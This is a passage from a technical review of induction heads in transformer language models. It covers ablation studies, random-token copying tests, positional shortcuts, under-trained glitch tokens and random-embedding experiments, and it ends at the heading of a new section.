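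The formula makes precise the condition that Elhage, Olsson and their colleagues stated in words. It also shows why smoothing matters. Strict counting gives zero probability to a successor that has not appeared yet, so the loss is infinite if that successor appears later.

The condition can fail on ordinary text, such as the alphabetical staff list "Dr Adams, Dr Baker, Dr Clarke, Dr". The rule divides its prediction among Adams, Baker and Clarke. All three are wrong because the list names each person once, and a longer list would only add more wrong candidates.

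The correct next word can also change partway through a text. If the minutes of a meeting mention "Chair Okafor" nine times before Lund takes over, the counts make "Okafor" the likelier word after "Chair" until "Chair Lund" has also appeared nine times. The error lasts longer when the text before the change was more consistent.

*From Copying to Composition* (2026) studies tasks in which the prompt shows some combinations and the model must also produce unseen ones. In a control experiment, the researchers silenced the 16 heads with the highest induction scores in Pythia, a family of open models. Accuracy on combinations from the prompt fell from 0.66 to 0.26 in one case and from 0.81 to 0.56 in another. The share of exact answers on unseen combinations rose only from 0.03 to 0.07 and from 0.05 to 0.11. Weakening the copying removed some competition for the right answer, but the model still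 needed another way to find that answer.

A model also has to learn that prompts usually continue their own patterns. Edelman and colleagues point out that this assumption isn't built into training the way the assumption about the corpus is.

### Longer matches and wider context

If a head matches more than one token, the earlier text has to predict the later text only where this wider context is the same. Edelman and colleagues found that transformers with three heads per layer learned to predict from the previous two tokens, while models with one head per layer did no better than bigram counting. The extra heads in the first layer look back different distances. *Selective Induction Heads* mixed chains with different lags, so that the useful token could be one, two or more places back, and three-layer transformers learned to work out the right lag from the prompt.

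Large language models also favour longer matches. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on passages from four novels. On average, a token that followed a one-token match got 1.7 times as much attention as other tokens at the same distance. After a two-token match it got 3.8 times as much, and after three or more, 4.6 times. Oskin describes this as the exponential weighting that D'Angelo and colleagues predict. Attention does rise with match length, but exponential weighting at a constant rate would multiply it by the same factor for each extra matching token. Here the second token more than doubles attention, while further tokens add only about a fifth.

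Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested whether heads could learn from the prompt which successor to choose. They used random tokens so that knowledge of English couldn't help. They put eight tokens in four different orders, then arranged eight copies of each resulting sequence in shuffled order. The same token therefore had different successors in different sequences, and a head that attended equally to all its successors would often mislead the model.

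Three models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these sequences. As they did, some of their induction heads, which Saanum and colleagues call adaptive heads, began to attend to the successor from the right ordering. These were mostly in later layers. Static heads in earlier layers kept spreading their attention over all the successors. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest model's predictions became much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

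The adaptive heads depend on earlier heads that carry information about the preceding tokens. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Saanum and colleagues removed one of these earlier heads, which attended to the previous token. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it lost almost all of its preference for the correct ones. A head can therefore get the wider context entirely from the prompt, without any corpus statistics about the tokens involved.

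Their tests on English are harder to interpret. One prompt mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then says that the writer liked the Alamo and ends with "San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head attended to both about equally. The prompt connects the Alamo with San Antonio, so choosing "Antonio" requires no outside knowledge. Another prompt mentions Stephen Hawking and Stephen King, says that the writer wanted fiction, and ends with "Stephen". It doesn't say that King writes fiction, so a model needs knowledge from training to choose "King". Saanum and colleagues acknowledge that the context may come from either the prompt or training. They report all 32 English test cases together, so the overall result doesn't separate the two sources.

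Oskin found signs of such choices in novels. He picked 16 heads that find an earlier copy of the current word and help predict what comes next, and compared them with a rule that picks the copy with the longest matching run of tokens before it. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads gave a prediction, they were right and the rule was wrong. In roughly four-fifths of those, the passage the heads chose shared no preceding token with the current one, but it was usually about the same scene or person. Oskin notes that little overlap is to be expected in these cases. He also didn't ablate any heads, so the result shows a pattern in attention, not what caused the prediction.

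### Copying words by meaning

Some heads copy whole words instead of single tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) call them concept induction heads in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. Suppose a text contains "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", and the model is about to repeat it. An ordinary induction head attends to "window", the next token to copy. A concept induction head attends to "ane", where the model has gathered information about the whole word.

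Feucht and colleagues found these heads by running four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts that repeated a multi-token name. They moved one head's output at a time into a run where the first copy of the name was missing, and checked whether the name's second token became more likely one step early. Few of the top-scoring heads also scored highly at copying single random tokens.

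In Llama-2-7b, removing the token heads by replacing their outputs with average values ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation intact. Removing the concept heads in the same way made the model worse at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but left literal copying intact. Without 32 of its token heads, the model paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Llama-3-8b, also without 32 token heads, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Results for Pythia were less clear.

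Concept heads can also raise the probability of a word that isn't in the prompt. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of 80 of these heads while Llama-2-7b was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. They then inserted those outputs into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had carried the word's meaning while other parts of the model supplied the language.

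### Does loose matching bring corpus statistics back?

We can write a looser version of the counting rule as

P(m) ∝ sum over earlier positions j that hold m of exp(similarity between the current context and the context before j)

If "similarity" only counts identical tokens, the rule is D'Angelo and colleagues' estimator without the start token. If it also counts related words, the result depends on how similar training has made them. Suppose a text has "cat sat" twice and "dog barked" once, and the current word is "dog". An exact match has weight 20, and we ignore non-matches. If training has given a match between "cat" and "dog" a weight of 5, "barked" gets 20/30, or 0.67, and "sat" gets 10/30, or 0.33. If that weight were only 1, "sat" would get 2/22, or 0.09.

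The head can do this without storing any pair, but models learn which words are similar largely from the words that appear near them in the corpus. Corpus statistics therefore affect which earlier passages count as evidence, but the candidates still come from the prompt. The Stephen King example works in much the same way, except that the model uses a learned fact to choose between two candidates.

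Concept heads depend on the corpus more directly. To carry "windowpane" as a unit, a model must have learned that "window", "p" and "ane" belong together, which is close to knowing a trigram. Feucht and colleagues measured how much any head could promote a random token two places ahead, and the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names. The claim that induction needs no corpus statistics therefore fits token heads that match tokens exactly much better than concept heads. But on ordinary English, a model can use either kind. Llama-2-7b could still copy lists of English words with either group removed, so a correct copy of familiar text isn't enough to determine which heads produced it.

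## Tests on random and unfamiliar sequences

Random tokens remove much of this ambiguity, but a head can pass some tests that use them without following the induction rule.

### The repeated-random-token test

Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated them four times after a start-of-sequence token. A shorter version with two copies of four tokens would be K R M T K R M T. At the second K, an induction head should attend to the first R. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention to such positions over ten sequences. Without the start token, some heads that match prefixes on real text can score unusually low.

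Olsson and colleagues scored copying separately, on 25 random tokens with no repeats. They calculated how the head's output changed each token's logit, subtracted the average change and set negative values to zero, so that only boosts counted. The copying score compares the boost to the attended token with the boosts to all tokens in the sample, on a scale from −1 to 1.

A head needs high scores on both measures, since it could attend to the right token but write something unrelated, or copy whatever it attends to without detecting repeats. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces the training examples that promote induction heads, was worse at finding those examples when it used a score based on attention alone.

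Both scores are matters of degree, but some heads score far above chance. In small attention-only models, the scores correlate well with the eigenvalue measures described earlier. The test doesn't cover the rarest tokens, where a general rule might be most likely to fail.

### Why a table of pairs can't predict the repeat

A bigram table's prediction depends only on the current token. If the table gives R a probability of one in a million after the first K, it gives R the same probability after the second K, so any improvement between the two copies must have another source. The same is true of a table of longer n-grams, except for the first few tokens of the second copy, where the preceding context differs.

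Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses this difference to measure copying. Each prompt has 128 uniformly random tokens and then an exact copy of them. The induction gain is

gain = (average loss in the first copy) − (average loss in the second copy)

A bigram table has a gain of almost exactly zero, because its loss can differ between the two copies only at the point where they meet. Its loss is also high in both copies. Treating every token in GPT-2's vocabulary as equally likely gives a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. A table built from English has a higher average loss than this, because it puts extra probability on familiar pairs that rarely occur in random text. A model that copies perfectly has a loss near zero in the second copy.

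The copying rule is therefore enough to predict the repeat where no n-gram table could help. But a head that passes this test could still contain such a table, in the plausibility term described earlier. That term would hardly change the head's score, because random tokens rarely form pairs that are common in the corpus.

On ordinary text, the plausibility term could matter a lot. Suppose "New York" and "New Quay" each appear once in a prompt, and the current token is "New". If each match scores 5, the head attends equally to "York" and "Quay". If the plausibility term adds 2 for the common pair, "York" scores 7 and "Quay" stays at 5. Ignoring other positions, "York" then gets 88% of the attention and "Quay" gets 12%, although the prompt supports them equally.

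Real induction heads don't rely only on exact one-token matches. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes testing this in two-layer models by replacing heads' attention with idealised versions. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, attention to the start token and to exact one-token matches recovered only about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. The remaining quarter could come from looser matching, stored preferences or something else.

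### A head that raises any token already present

A model could also predict the second copy better by raising the probability of every token that has already appeared, regardless of order. This also helps on ordinary text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, appear earlier in their 4,000-token context.

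The habit could account for much of the improvement on random tokens. If a model gives each of 25 tokens an equal probability, its loss is ln 25, or about 3.2. That is 70% below the original loss of 10.8, and the strategy uses no information about which token follows which. With Wang's 128 tokens, the same strategy reduces the loss to 4.9. A large fall in loss is therefore weak evidence for the induction rule unless the loss goes well below these values. The prefix-matching score is less vulnerable to this problem, because a head that spreads its attention over all the tokens gets a low score.

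Shuffling the context is a direct control for distinguishing the induction rule from a general boost to every token present. Suppose the first four tokens are K T R M instead of K R M T, and the second part still begins with K. A head that boosts every token present would boost R as much as before, but the induction rule would now predict T, because T follows K in the shuffled context.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested four families of open models from 2023 and 2024. They put 500 common English words in random order and then repeated a word from the middle of the list. They averaged the next-word probabilities over 5,000 shuffles so that associations such as "blue" and "sky" cancelled out. The induction rule predicts a peak at the word that followed the repeated word in the list. A general tendency to repeat earlier words would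 instead raise the probability of every word in the list, and a bigram table would favour no position.

Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9b showed that peak both before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Mistral-7B showed it only after tuning, and before that it favoured repeating the current word. Llama-3.1-8B showed only a slight increase.

Bajaj and colleagues then removed the heads with the highest induction scores. In instruction-tuned Qwen, the probability of the correct next word fell from 0.42% with one head removed to 0.02% with 100 removed. In Mistral, it fell from 4.3% to 1.4%. These probabilities are low partly because one repeated word is weak evidence that a list of 500 words has started again.

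Llama can copy even though it shows almost no peak. In another experiment, the prompt showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and then a new list for the model to reproduce. Llama and Qwen learned this task, but Mistral and Gemma did not learn it reliably. Removing induction heads from Llama and Qwen reduced their accuracy more than removing random heads did.

Removing random heads in the 500-word test often made the successor more likely. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of these heads normally compete with copying. Olsson and colleagues found a similar effect in small models, where removing most heads other than induction heads increased their measure of in-context learning. They suggested that the removal made ordinary prediction worse, leaving more tokens that the model could predict only from the context.

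### A head that looks back a fixed distance

In the test with 25 repeated tokens, the right token to copy is always 24 positions before the current one. A head that always attends 24 positions back would pass without comparing any tokens. Varying the distance between the copies reveals this, because the head would then attend to the wrong token.

In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) show that a model can learn a positional shortcut of this sort. In their task, a trigger token appears twice, and the model has to predict the token that followed it the first time. In training, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. With three fillers in each gap, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. The model can find the answer by looking halfway back to the start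 of the sequence, whatever the trigger is.

One test of the models used unequal gaps. With one filler before the first trigger and five between the answer and the second trigger, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is at position 3. The shortcut gives the token at position 5, which is wrong.

A single-layer model trained only on gaps of three fillers learned a strong link from position 9 to position 5. Kawata and colleagues supplied each token's predecessor in the input, so this model could have followed the induction rule without a previous-token head. When they trained it on gaps of three to eight fillers, the links became weaker and spread over several positions, while the signal from matching the trigger stayed strong. As the range of gaps grew, models chose the positional shortcut's answer less often. Three-layer transformers showed a similar but more gradual change.

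A perfect score on equally spaced repeats can therefore come from a rule that ignores the tokens. Such a rule is less likely in a language model, since repeats in ordinary text occur at many distances. Bajaj and colleagues also found evidence against it. They chose heads that attended 999 positions back on repeated lists of 1,000 tokens, and removing those heads also reduced copying from 249 positions back.

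### Learning frequencies first, then the rule

Song and colleagues trained the two-layer copying model described earlier on sequences with varied gaps, then tested it on a different distribution of tokens. The model had one head per layer and no MLPs. Each sequence contained 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64, including two copies of a random segment surrounded by random filler.

| | Training | Unfamiliar test |
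|---|---|---|
| Token frequencies | Skewed (power law) | Uniform |
| Length of repeated segment | 10 to 19 tokens | 25 tokens |
| Distance between copies | 10 to 53 positions | 25 to 38 positions |

The experiment used new sequences at every training step, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising particular ones. The accuracy measure covered the second copy of each sequence except its first few tokens, because the model needs those to recognise the repeat.

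At first, the model learned which tokens were common and predicted the most common one regardless of the sequence. This reduced its errors on sequences like those in training but not on the uniform ones, where no token is more common than the others. It then learned to copy, and its errors fell on both kinds of sequence. Three larger models, one with MLPs and two with more layers and heads, showed the same two stages.

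After training, the two-layer model made fewer errors on the unfamiliar sequences than on the familiar ones. Song and colleagues attribute this to the longer repeats, which give the model more evidence. The uniform token frequencies probably helped too. In a vocabulary of only 64 tokens, chance repetition often produces false matches, but less often when no token is especially common.

A one-layer model did not learn to copy in 20,000 steps, which fits the earlier argument that one layer can't match a token's predecessor. Its predictions matched the skewed training frequencies almost exactly, even on uniform test sequences, where the statistics it had stored no longer applied.

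The experiment is evidence that the copying rule works on new arrangements and frequencies of familiar tokens. Song and colleagues drew the training tokens independently, so the data had no useful bigram statistics, and the experiment can't show whether common pairs would affect the induction head of a model that had also learned them. Models failed to learn the rule when they saw too few different repeated segments in training.

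### Removing induction heads from large models

Olsson and colleagues removed heads only from their small models, because the computation needed to test every head this way rises quickly with model size. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with more layers and MLPs, so results from the small models may not hold for them.

Song and colleagues tested eight models with roughly 7 to 11 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. They ranked the heads by their attention on repeated blocks of 25 random tokens and set the attention of the top 50 to zero. As a control, they removed 50 randomly chosen heads instead.

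In the prompt for one task, Anna and Matthew go to the station and Anna gives a basketball to someone. The model has to choose between the two names, and the right answer is Matthew. The unfamiliar version replaces the names with arbitrary symbols such as "&^" and "#$". In another task, the prompt gives examples of objects and their categories, and the model has to categorize a new object. The unfamiliar version replaces the labels "sport", "plant" and "animal" with symbols, so the model must infer from the examples what each symbol stands for.

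Removing induction heads had little effect on accuracy on the ordinary versions, but on the versions with symbols it reduced accuracy much more than removing random heads did. Song and colleagues suggest that models solve the ordinary versions with memorised facts but also need induction heads when symbols replace the words.

That explanation fits the category task, since a model can learn from training that tennis is a sport. It fits the name task less well, because corpus statistics can't be used to determine who received the basketball. Other heads may find the answer in that task. Wang's map of GPT-2 small includes "name-mover" heads, which earlier researchers had found by studying this same task. A model that still succeeds without its induction heads has another way to find the answer, which need not be a table of corpus statistics.

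Song and colleagues also used GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, with ten worked solutions in each prompt. For the unfamiliar version, they turned 12 of the problems into templates, replaced names and objects with symbols, and chose new numbers. The table shows accuracy for two 70-billion-parameter models before and after 250 of the 5,120 heads in each (about 5%) were removed.

| Model | Problems | Intact | Without 250 induction heads | Without 250 random heads |
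|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | Symbols | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Llama2-70B | Ordinary | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama3-70B | Symbols | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Llama3-70B | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

In the arithmetic task, unlike the name and category tasks, performance fell about as much on ordinary problems as on the ones with symbols. Song and colleagues think this may be because a worked solution reuses its own intermediate results. If one step finds that some trees make 640 logs, a later step has to use 640 again, and corpus statistics are little help in predicting that number. Even an ordinary problem therefore contains unfamiliar text that the model needs to copy.

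The intact models did better on the symbol problems because these were easier. Song and colleagues based the templates on problems that the much smaller Llama2-7B had solved. The fair comparison is therefore between removing induction heads and removing random heads on the same problems.

With 100 induction heads removed, Llama3-70B still scored 0.95 on the problems with symbols, but with 150 removed it scored 0.61. Removing only a few heads could therefore make induction look unimportant, because the remaining induction heads can still do the copying.

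Heads that pass the random-token test also help models match words that have the same meaning but different tokens. In a task where a list of lower-case words reappears in capitals, removing more induction heads consistently reduced the accuracy of Pythia models with 36 million to 7 billion parameters.

### Newer tests

Wang found similar redundancy in GPT-2 small with a more careful control. Freezing the outputs of five induction heads at their average values removed 60.8% of the induction gain. Wang had also used the weights alone to identify a group of 30 closely connected heads, which included those five. Freezing the whole group removed 94.7% of the gain. Freezing control groups with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%, so the number of heads and their layers alone don't explain the loss.

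Most of the other heads in the group had little effect when Wang froze them individually, so they seem to support or replace the main induction heads. A test of one head at a time would miss much of their contribution. Wang repeated the experiment on six models, up to Pythia-2.8B, all from before 2025.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a much more concentrated effect in Llama-3.1-8B. On prompts with ten examples, removing one induction head made little difference, but removing more than three largely stopped the model from detecting the target patterns. The model could make up for some missing heads when the repetition was in the meaning of the text. Song and colleagues found a similar contrast between symbols and ordinary words, though on different tasks.

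Removing heads can also affect more than copying, because one head may have several functions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) addresses this in models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters by distinguishing induction heads from function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate. Before removing the top induction heads, the study excludes the 2% of heads that score highest as function-vector heads, and it does the reverse before removing the top function-vector heads. Song and colleagues did not separate the two, so some of the drop in performance on their category and arithmetic tasks may come from removing heads that have both functions.

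Godey and Artzi added a copying component to newly trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The component selects an earlier position in the text and raises the probability of the token there, while the model's usual output layer determines how much this affects the prediction. Models with the component relied on fewer induction heads, which suggests that the component took over part of their function.

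They also found that standard transformers fail a simple artificial copying task when the vocabulary is large. They attribute this mainly to the output layer, which has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens and so discards much of the training signal. Attention layers can easily express the induction rule, but training may still not teach the model to copy every token in a large vocabulary.

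## Why copying still varies with the token and the distance

If relabelling symmetry were exact, an induction head's copying table would be a multiple of the identity plus a constant. No real attention head can have such a table. In GPT-2 small, everything an induction head copies passes through 64 dimensions, so every column of its copying table is a mixture of the same 64 patterns of boosts. An identity table for the model's 50,257 tokens would need about 50,000 independent patterns.

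Picking out one token from 50,257 takes less than 16 bits, and the 64 dimensions can hold far more than that. But the boost for each candidate is a dot product, so tokens whose vectors point in similar directions get similar boosts.

Suppose the head gives every token a random direction in its 64 dimensions. When the head boosts the right token, the most similar of the other 50,256 typically gets about half as much. The right token still ranks first, but in the earlier example, where full attention raised a logit by 10, another token would gain about 5. In 32 dimensions, the most similar token gets about two-thirds of the boost. Real embeddings are not random, and related tokens overlap more than this. Several induction heads that use different directions can reduce the overlap.

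The match on A also has to pass through narrow channels, first in the previous-token head and then in the induction head's QK circuit. This probably matters less than it does for B, because A only has to be distinguished from the other tokens in the prompt and B from the whole vocabulary.

### Measuring the rule token by token

One researcher measured how much this matters in a two-layer model without MLPs, 256 numbers wide, whose heads have 32 dimensions each. The test sequences had the form … A B … A, where A, B and the ten tokens in each gap were random. For comparison, the researcher shuffled everything except the final A, so that B almost never followed A. Induction strength is the difference in the log-odds of B:

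strength = log [P(B) / (1 − P(B))] in the original order − log [P(B) / (1 − P(B))] in the shuffled order

If the original order raises B's probability from 0.1% to 10%, the strength is about 4.7. A general boost to every token present mostly cancels, as in the shuffling test described earlier. The direct path's contribution to B's logit also mostly cancels, because the current token is A in both versions.

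For each of the first 10,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the researcher averaged the strength over 256 sequences with that token as A and another 256 with it as B. Strength was fairly high for almost every token, so the model's copying was not limited to a small set. But strength varied widely between tokens, which would not happen with an ideal copying rule.

Tokens whose output embeddings resembled B's were also boosted, gaining roughly half as much as B did relative to random tokens. Compression would spread the boost to similar tokens, but a simple version of it doesn't explain why the boost dropped sharply between B and its nearest neighbour, then only slightly between the first neighbour and the fifteenth. The model may have a separate way of using B's presence in the prompt.

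The researcher considered two ways a small model might fit the rule into so little space. In the first, B's position holds both B and a heavily compressed copy of A. The model must then store B more precisely than A, so copying strength should vary more between tokens in the role of B than between tokens in the role of A, but the two spreads were similar. In the second, the previous-token head subtracts A, leaving B − A at B's position. The induction head copies this difference to the final position, where the A already in the residual stream cancels the −A and leaves B. The researcher concluded that neither explained the results well.

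These figures describe the whole model's output, so they don't show whether the variation comes from the induction heads. The sample also leaves out most rare tokens, because tokenizers usually create and number common combinations first. Even so, the rule worked for nearly all the tokens tested in this model, but to very different degrees, which contradicts the literal reading of "whatever A and B are".

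### Tokens the model has hardly seen

Copying fails much more severely for tokens that barely occurred in training. A company often builds its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, from different data than it uses to train the model. A string can therefore get its own token but almost never appear in the model's training data.

An induction head works poorly on such a token. In models with separate input and output embeddings, training updates a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. Otherwise the embedding stays near its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay. In the earlier example, a match scored 5 and received 97% of the attention. That score depends on the product of two copies of A's embedding, so shrinking the embedding to a tenth of its length would cut the score to 0.05 and the attention to 21%. Layer normalisation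 can restore the length, but it can't turn the vector towards directions the heads have learned to use.

The output side has the opposite problem, because every training step affects all the output embeddings (Land and Bartolo, 2024, *Fishing for Magikarp*). If a token is never the right answer, training repeatedly lowers its logit until it is reliably very negative. Even a head that copied the token perfectly would have to overcome that negative logit.

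Rumbelow and Watkins drew attention to these failures in early 2023. They asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, then retested the suspicious ones with ChatGPT and ended up with 374 problem tokens. About 133 were "truly weird", such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which ChatGPT repeated as "distribute".

One commenter on their post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, suggests that the model's circuits for repeating tokens don't work on tokens they never had to handle in training, and that the model has learned never to output those tokens. Other commenters traced several of the strings to a Reddit community whose members count upwards by posting numbers. The data used to build the tokenizer probably included their usernames many times, while the model's training data left out most of those posts.

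The other 241 tokens were "merely confused", and they are more informative about corpus statistics. Most were fragments that rarely occur alone. ChatGPT repeated "ysics" as "physics" and "bsite" as "website", although it could produce the fragments in other settings. The model seems to have learned these tokens well, including what normally comes before them. It probably failed to repeat "ysics" because the fragment almost never follows a quotation mark in the corpus, and this outweighed the evidence from the prompt. If so, the copying may have worked but been overridden by statistics stored elsewhere in the model.

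Land and Bartolo tested the problem more systematically. One of their prompts shows 19 identical input–output pairs and then a final input, so the token has already appeared 39 times when the model has to produce it. Another repeats the token nine times in a row. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on all their prompts. Across a wide range of open models, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary was under-trained. Such tokens were rare in Pythia, whose tokenizer was trained on the same data as the model.

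In OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the length of a token's input embedding closely tracked how often the token had appeared in the training data, from the rarest tokens to the most common. Only 191 of the 49,575 tokens tested failed the repetition test. By this measure, the model can copy more than 99% of its vocabulary, though the test is lenient, since a token passes if its probability reaches 1% after dozens of repetitions.

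Newer models still have such tokens. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes tests in which DeepSeek's models, asked only to repeat " Nameeee", treated it as emoji or a mathematical expression. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether two models could repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17.17% of tokens failed at least one test, and in Qwen3.8-27B, 11.86% did. These rates aren't comparable with Land and Bartolo's, because a model can copy a token perfectly and still miscount its characters.

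Tang and colleagues also showed that failures often come from the token rather than the string it spells. Without changing the models' weights, they replaced a failing token with several ordinary tokens that spell the same text. Choosing the best replacement for each token fixed 85.10% of failures on average across ten models. Some of that gain probably came from the spelling and counting tests, which are easier when the model receives text in smaller pieces.

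### Replacing embeddings with random vectors

A stricter test of whether copying works for any token is to use a vector the model has never seen. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) defines structural in-context learning as solving a task from the prompt without depending on the contents of one or more embeddings, and tests for it by replacing those embeddings with random vectors.

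Their first experiment used BERT models, which read text in both directions. In sentences such as "The dog is happy", they replaced the noun and the adjective with random vectors and trained a simple classifier to tell which was which from the model's internal activity. A person can tell the noun from the adjective in "the gluck is wug". The classifier distinguished the two well early in the BERT models' training, but its accuracy had fallen to chance by the end.

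A second experiment is closer to copying. A small model was given a phrase such as "dog is happy" followed by the query "dog", and had to output "happy dog dog". If the query was the adjective, the answer followed a different pattern, so the model had to identify the query's word class and output the right tokens in the right order. With random vectors in place of the words, accuracy again rose early in training and then collapsed, even though the model could still use the prompt for familiar words.

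The embeddings changed at about the same time. They began as random vectors, so a new random vector looked like any other token's embedding. As training continued, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives moved far from where they had started and formed separate clusters. Accuracy on random vectors fell just as it became possible to tell a token's word class from its embedding alone. The later layers had adapted to embeddings with a particular structure, which a new random vector lacks.

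Anand and colleagues then reset all the embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps. The model could no longer rely on stored word classes, and it learned to solve the task almost perfectly with vectors it had never seen. But it also couldn't keep useful facts about words in its embeddings. When the resets stopped partway through training, the model learned the common words' classes and kept its ability to handle new vectors.

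A similar method worked on a pretrained model. GPT-2 large was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text with about 10% of tokens replaced by random vectors, and its original embeddings were restored after every step. The model was tested on the syllogism "All X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are what?" Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.02 to 0.927 when X was an unseen vector. With ordinary letters, accuracy fell slightly, from 0.933 to 0.923.

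The syllogism also shows why these results apply to induction heads only by analogy. Y followed the phrase "X are" earlier, so a head that matches those two tokens would promote Y, which is the wrong answer, and a model that copies well could score below chance. The other tasks require a model to infer word classes or patterns, and Anand and colleagues didn't measure induction heads in any of them. Their results are still consistent with the proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues about unseen symbols and the experiment by Gonon and colleagues with fresh vectors.

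### Copying over longer stretches

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can approximate the basic induction rule equally well for sequences of any length. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not produce them.

Godey and Artzi gave trained models with 1.7 billion parameters a random sequence followed by an exact copy. Ordinary models predicted the copy less well as the sequences grew longer. When the sequence and its copy totaled 2,048 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model had an average loss of 13.8 on the copy. Guessing uniformly over its vocabulary would have given a loss of 10.8, so the probability the model assigned to the correct token was, in geometric average, about a twentieth of that from uniform guessing. The input was shorter than the 4,096-token sequences the model had trained on.

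Repeated tokens can't explain much of this variation. In 1,024 random draws from a vocabulary of 49,152, only about 2% of tokens have a duplicate elsewhere in the same half, so nearly every token has only one match. Competition from the other positions is a more plausible cause. Giving a single match 90% of a head's attention requires a score gap of about 6.8 with 100 competing positions and 9.1 with 1,000.

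The positional encoding, which represents where tokens are, seems a less likely cause. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses a head's weights to calculate how strongly it is coupled to that encoding. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with higher induction scores tended to have weaker coupling, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. Position can still matter when there are several matches. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, found that some induction heads in a Qwen model favor the token after the first match and others the token after the latest.

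Distance alone also doesn't explain the failure. Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in repeated filler sentences and asked for it at the end of the prompt. The same full-attention model retrieved the number nearly every time in texts of up to about 4,000 tokens, wherever it was placed. The phrase "special magic number" appears both beside the digits and in the question, so the model has a distinctive phrase to match. A long random sequence has no familiar cue, and every position in it looks equally unusual. The random-token test therefore probably understates how far the model can copy in ordinary text.

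Godey and Artzi's models with the built-in copying module described earlier did much better. They calculate the probability of a token v as

P(v) = (1 − g) × P_output(v) + g × (sum of the module's attention to positions that hold v)

Here P_output is the usual prediction, and g is the weight the model gives to copying at that point. Once the module has found the right position, it copies the token exactly, without having to compress the token's identity through an attention head and then pick it out from the whole vocabulary.

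With this module, the full-attention model predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length tested. On sequences of 128 tokens, Godey and Artzi found 4 induction heads in the models with the module and 13 to 15 in the ordinary ones. They counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct position more than 30% of its attention on average.

Finding the match seems to be the easier part. In a smaller model, Godey and Artzi tried module sizes from 64 to 2,048 dimensions for comparing positions, and the size had almost no effect on how well the model predicted ordinary text. This supports the idea that A can be compressed heavily with little loss, though they didn't repeat the comparison on random sequences.

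The module also lets the training signal bypass the output layer. When Godey and Artzi blocked the signal that flows back through the module, most of its benefit disappeared. In their artificial copying task, each sequence repeats a single symbol. An ordinary model reached only 34% accuracy with a vocabulary of about 512,000 symbols, while the model with the module solved the task at every vocabulary size. The module did not improve models that read single bytes, which this explanation predicts because their vocabulary is only 257.

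### Token frequency without pair frequency

A head's performance can depend on the corpus even if the head stores no n-gram statistics. Suppose each token has one score for how well the head matches it and another for how well the head copies it. Common tokens have well-trained embeddings and tend to score higher on both. GPT-2's vocabulary would have about 100,000 of these scores, most of them a by-product of the embeddings, whereas a full table of bigram statistics would cover 2.5 billion possible token pairs.

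This account predicts that two common tokens that never occur together in the corpus, perhaps "York" followed by "seldom", would be easy to copy, while two very rare tokens would be hard to copy even if one always follows the other in training. A head that stored pair frequencies would instead favour the rare pair.

The measurements of induction strength can't show which of these accounts is right, because they average each token over random partners, which hides any effect of a particular pair. To find such an effect, researchers would have to estimate how strong induction is with each token as A and with each token as B, and then check whether common pairs show stronger induction than those two estimates predict.

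## When training produces the rule and when it produces a memorised table

An induction head can work without corpus frequencies, but a model still has to learn it from a corpus. Training changes the weights in whatever way reduces the loss. If the same patterns recur throughout the corpus, a model can often predict them as well by memorising them as by copying, and it may never learn the copying rule.

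### Too few patterns

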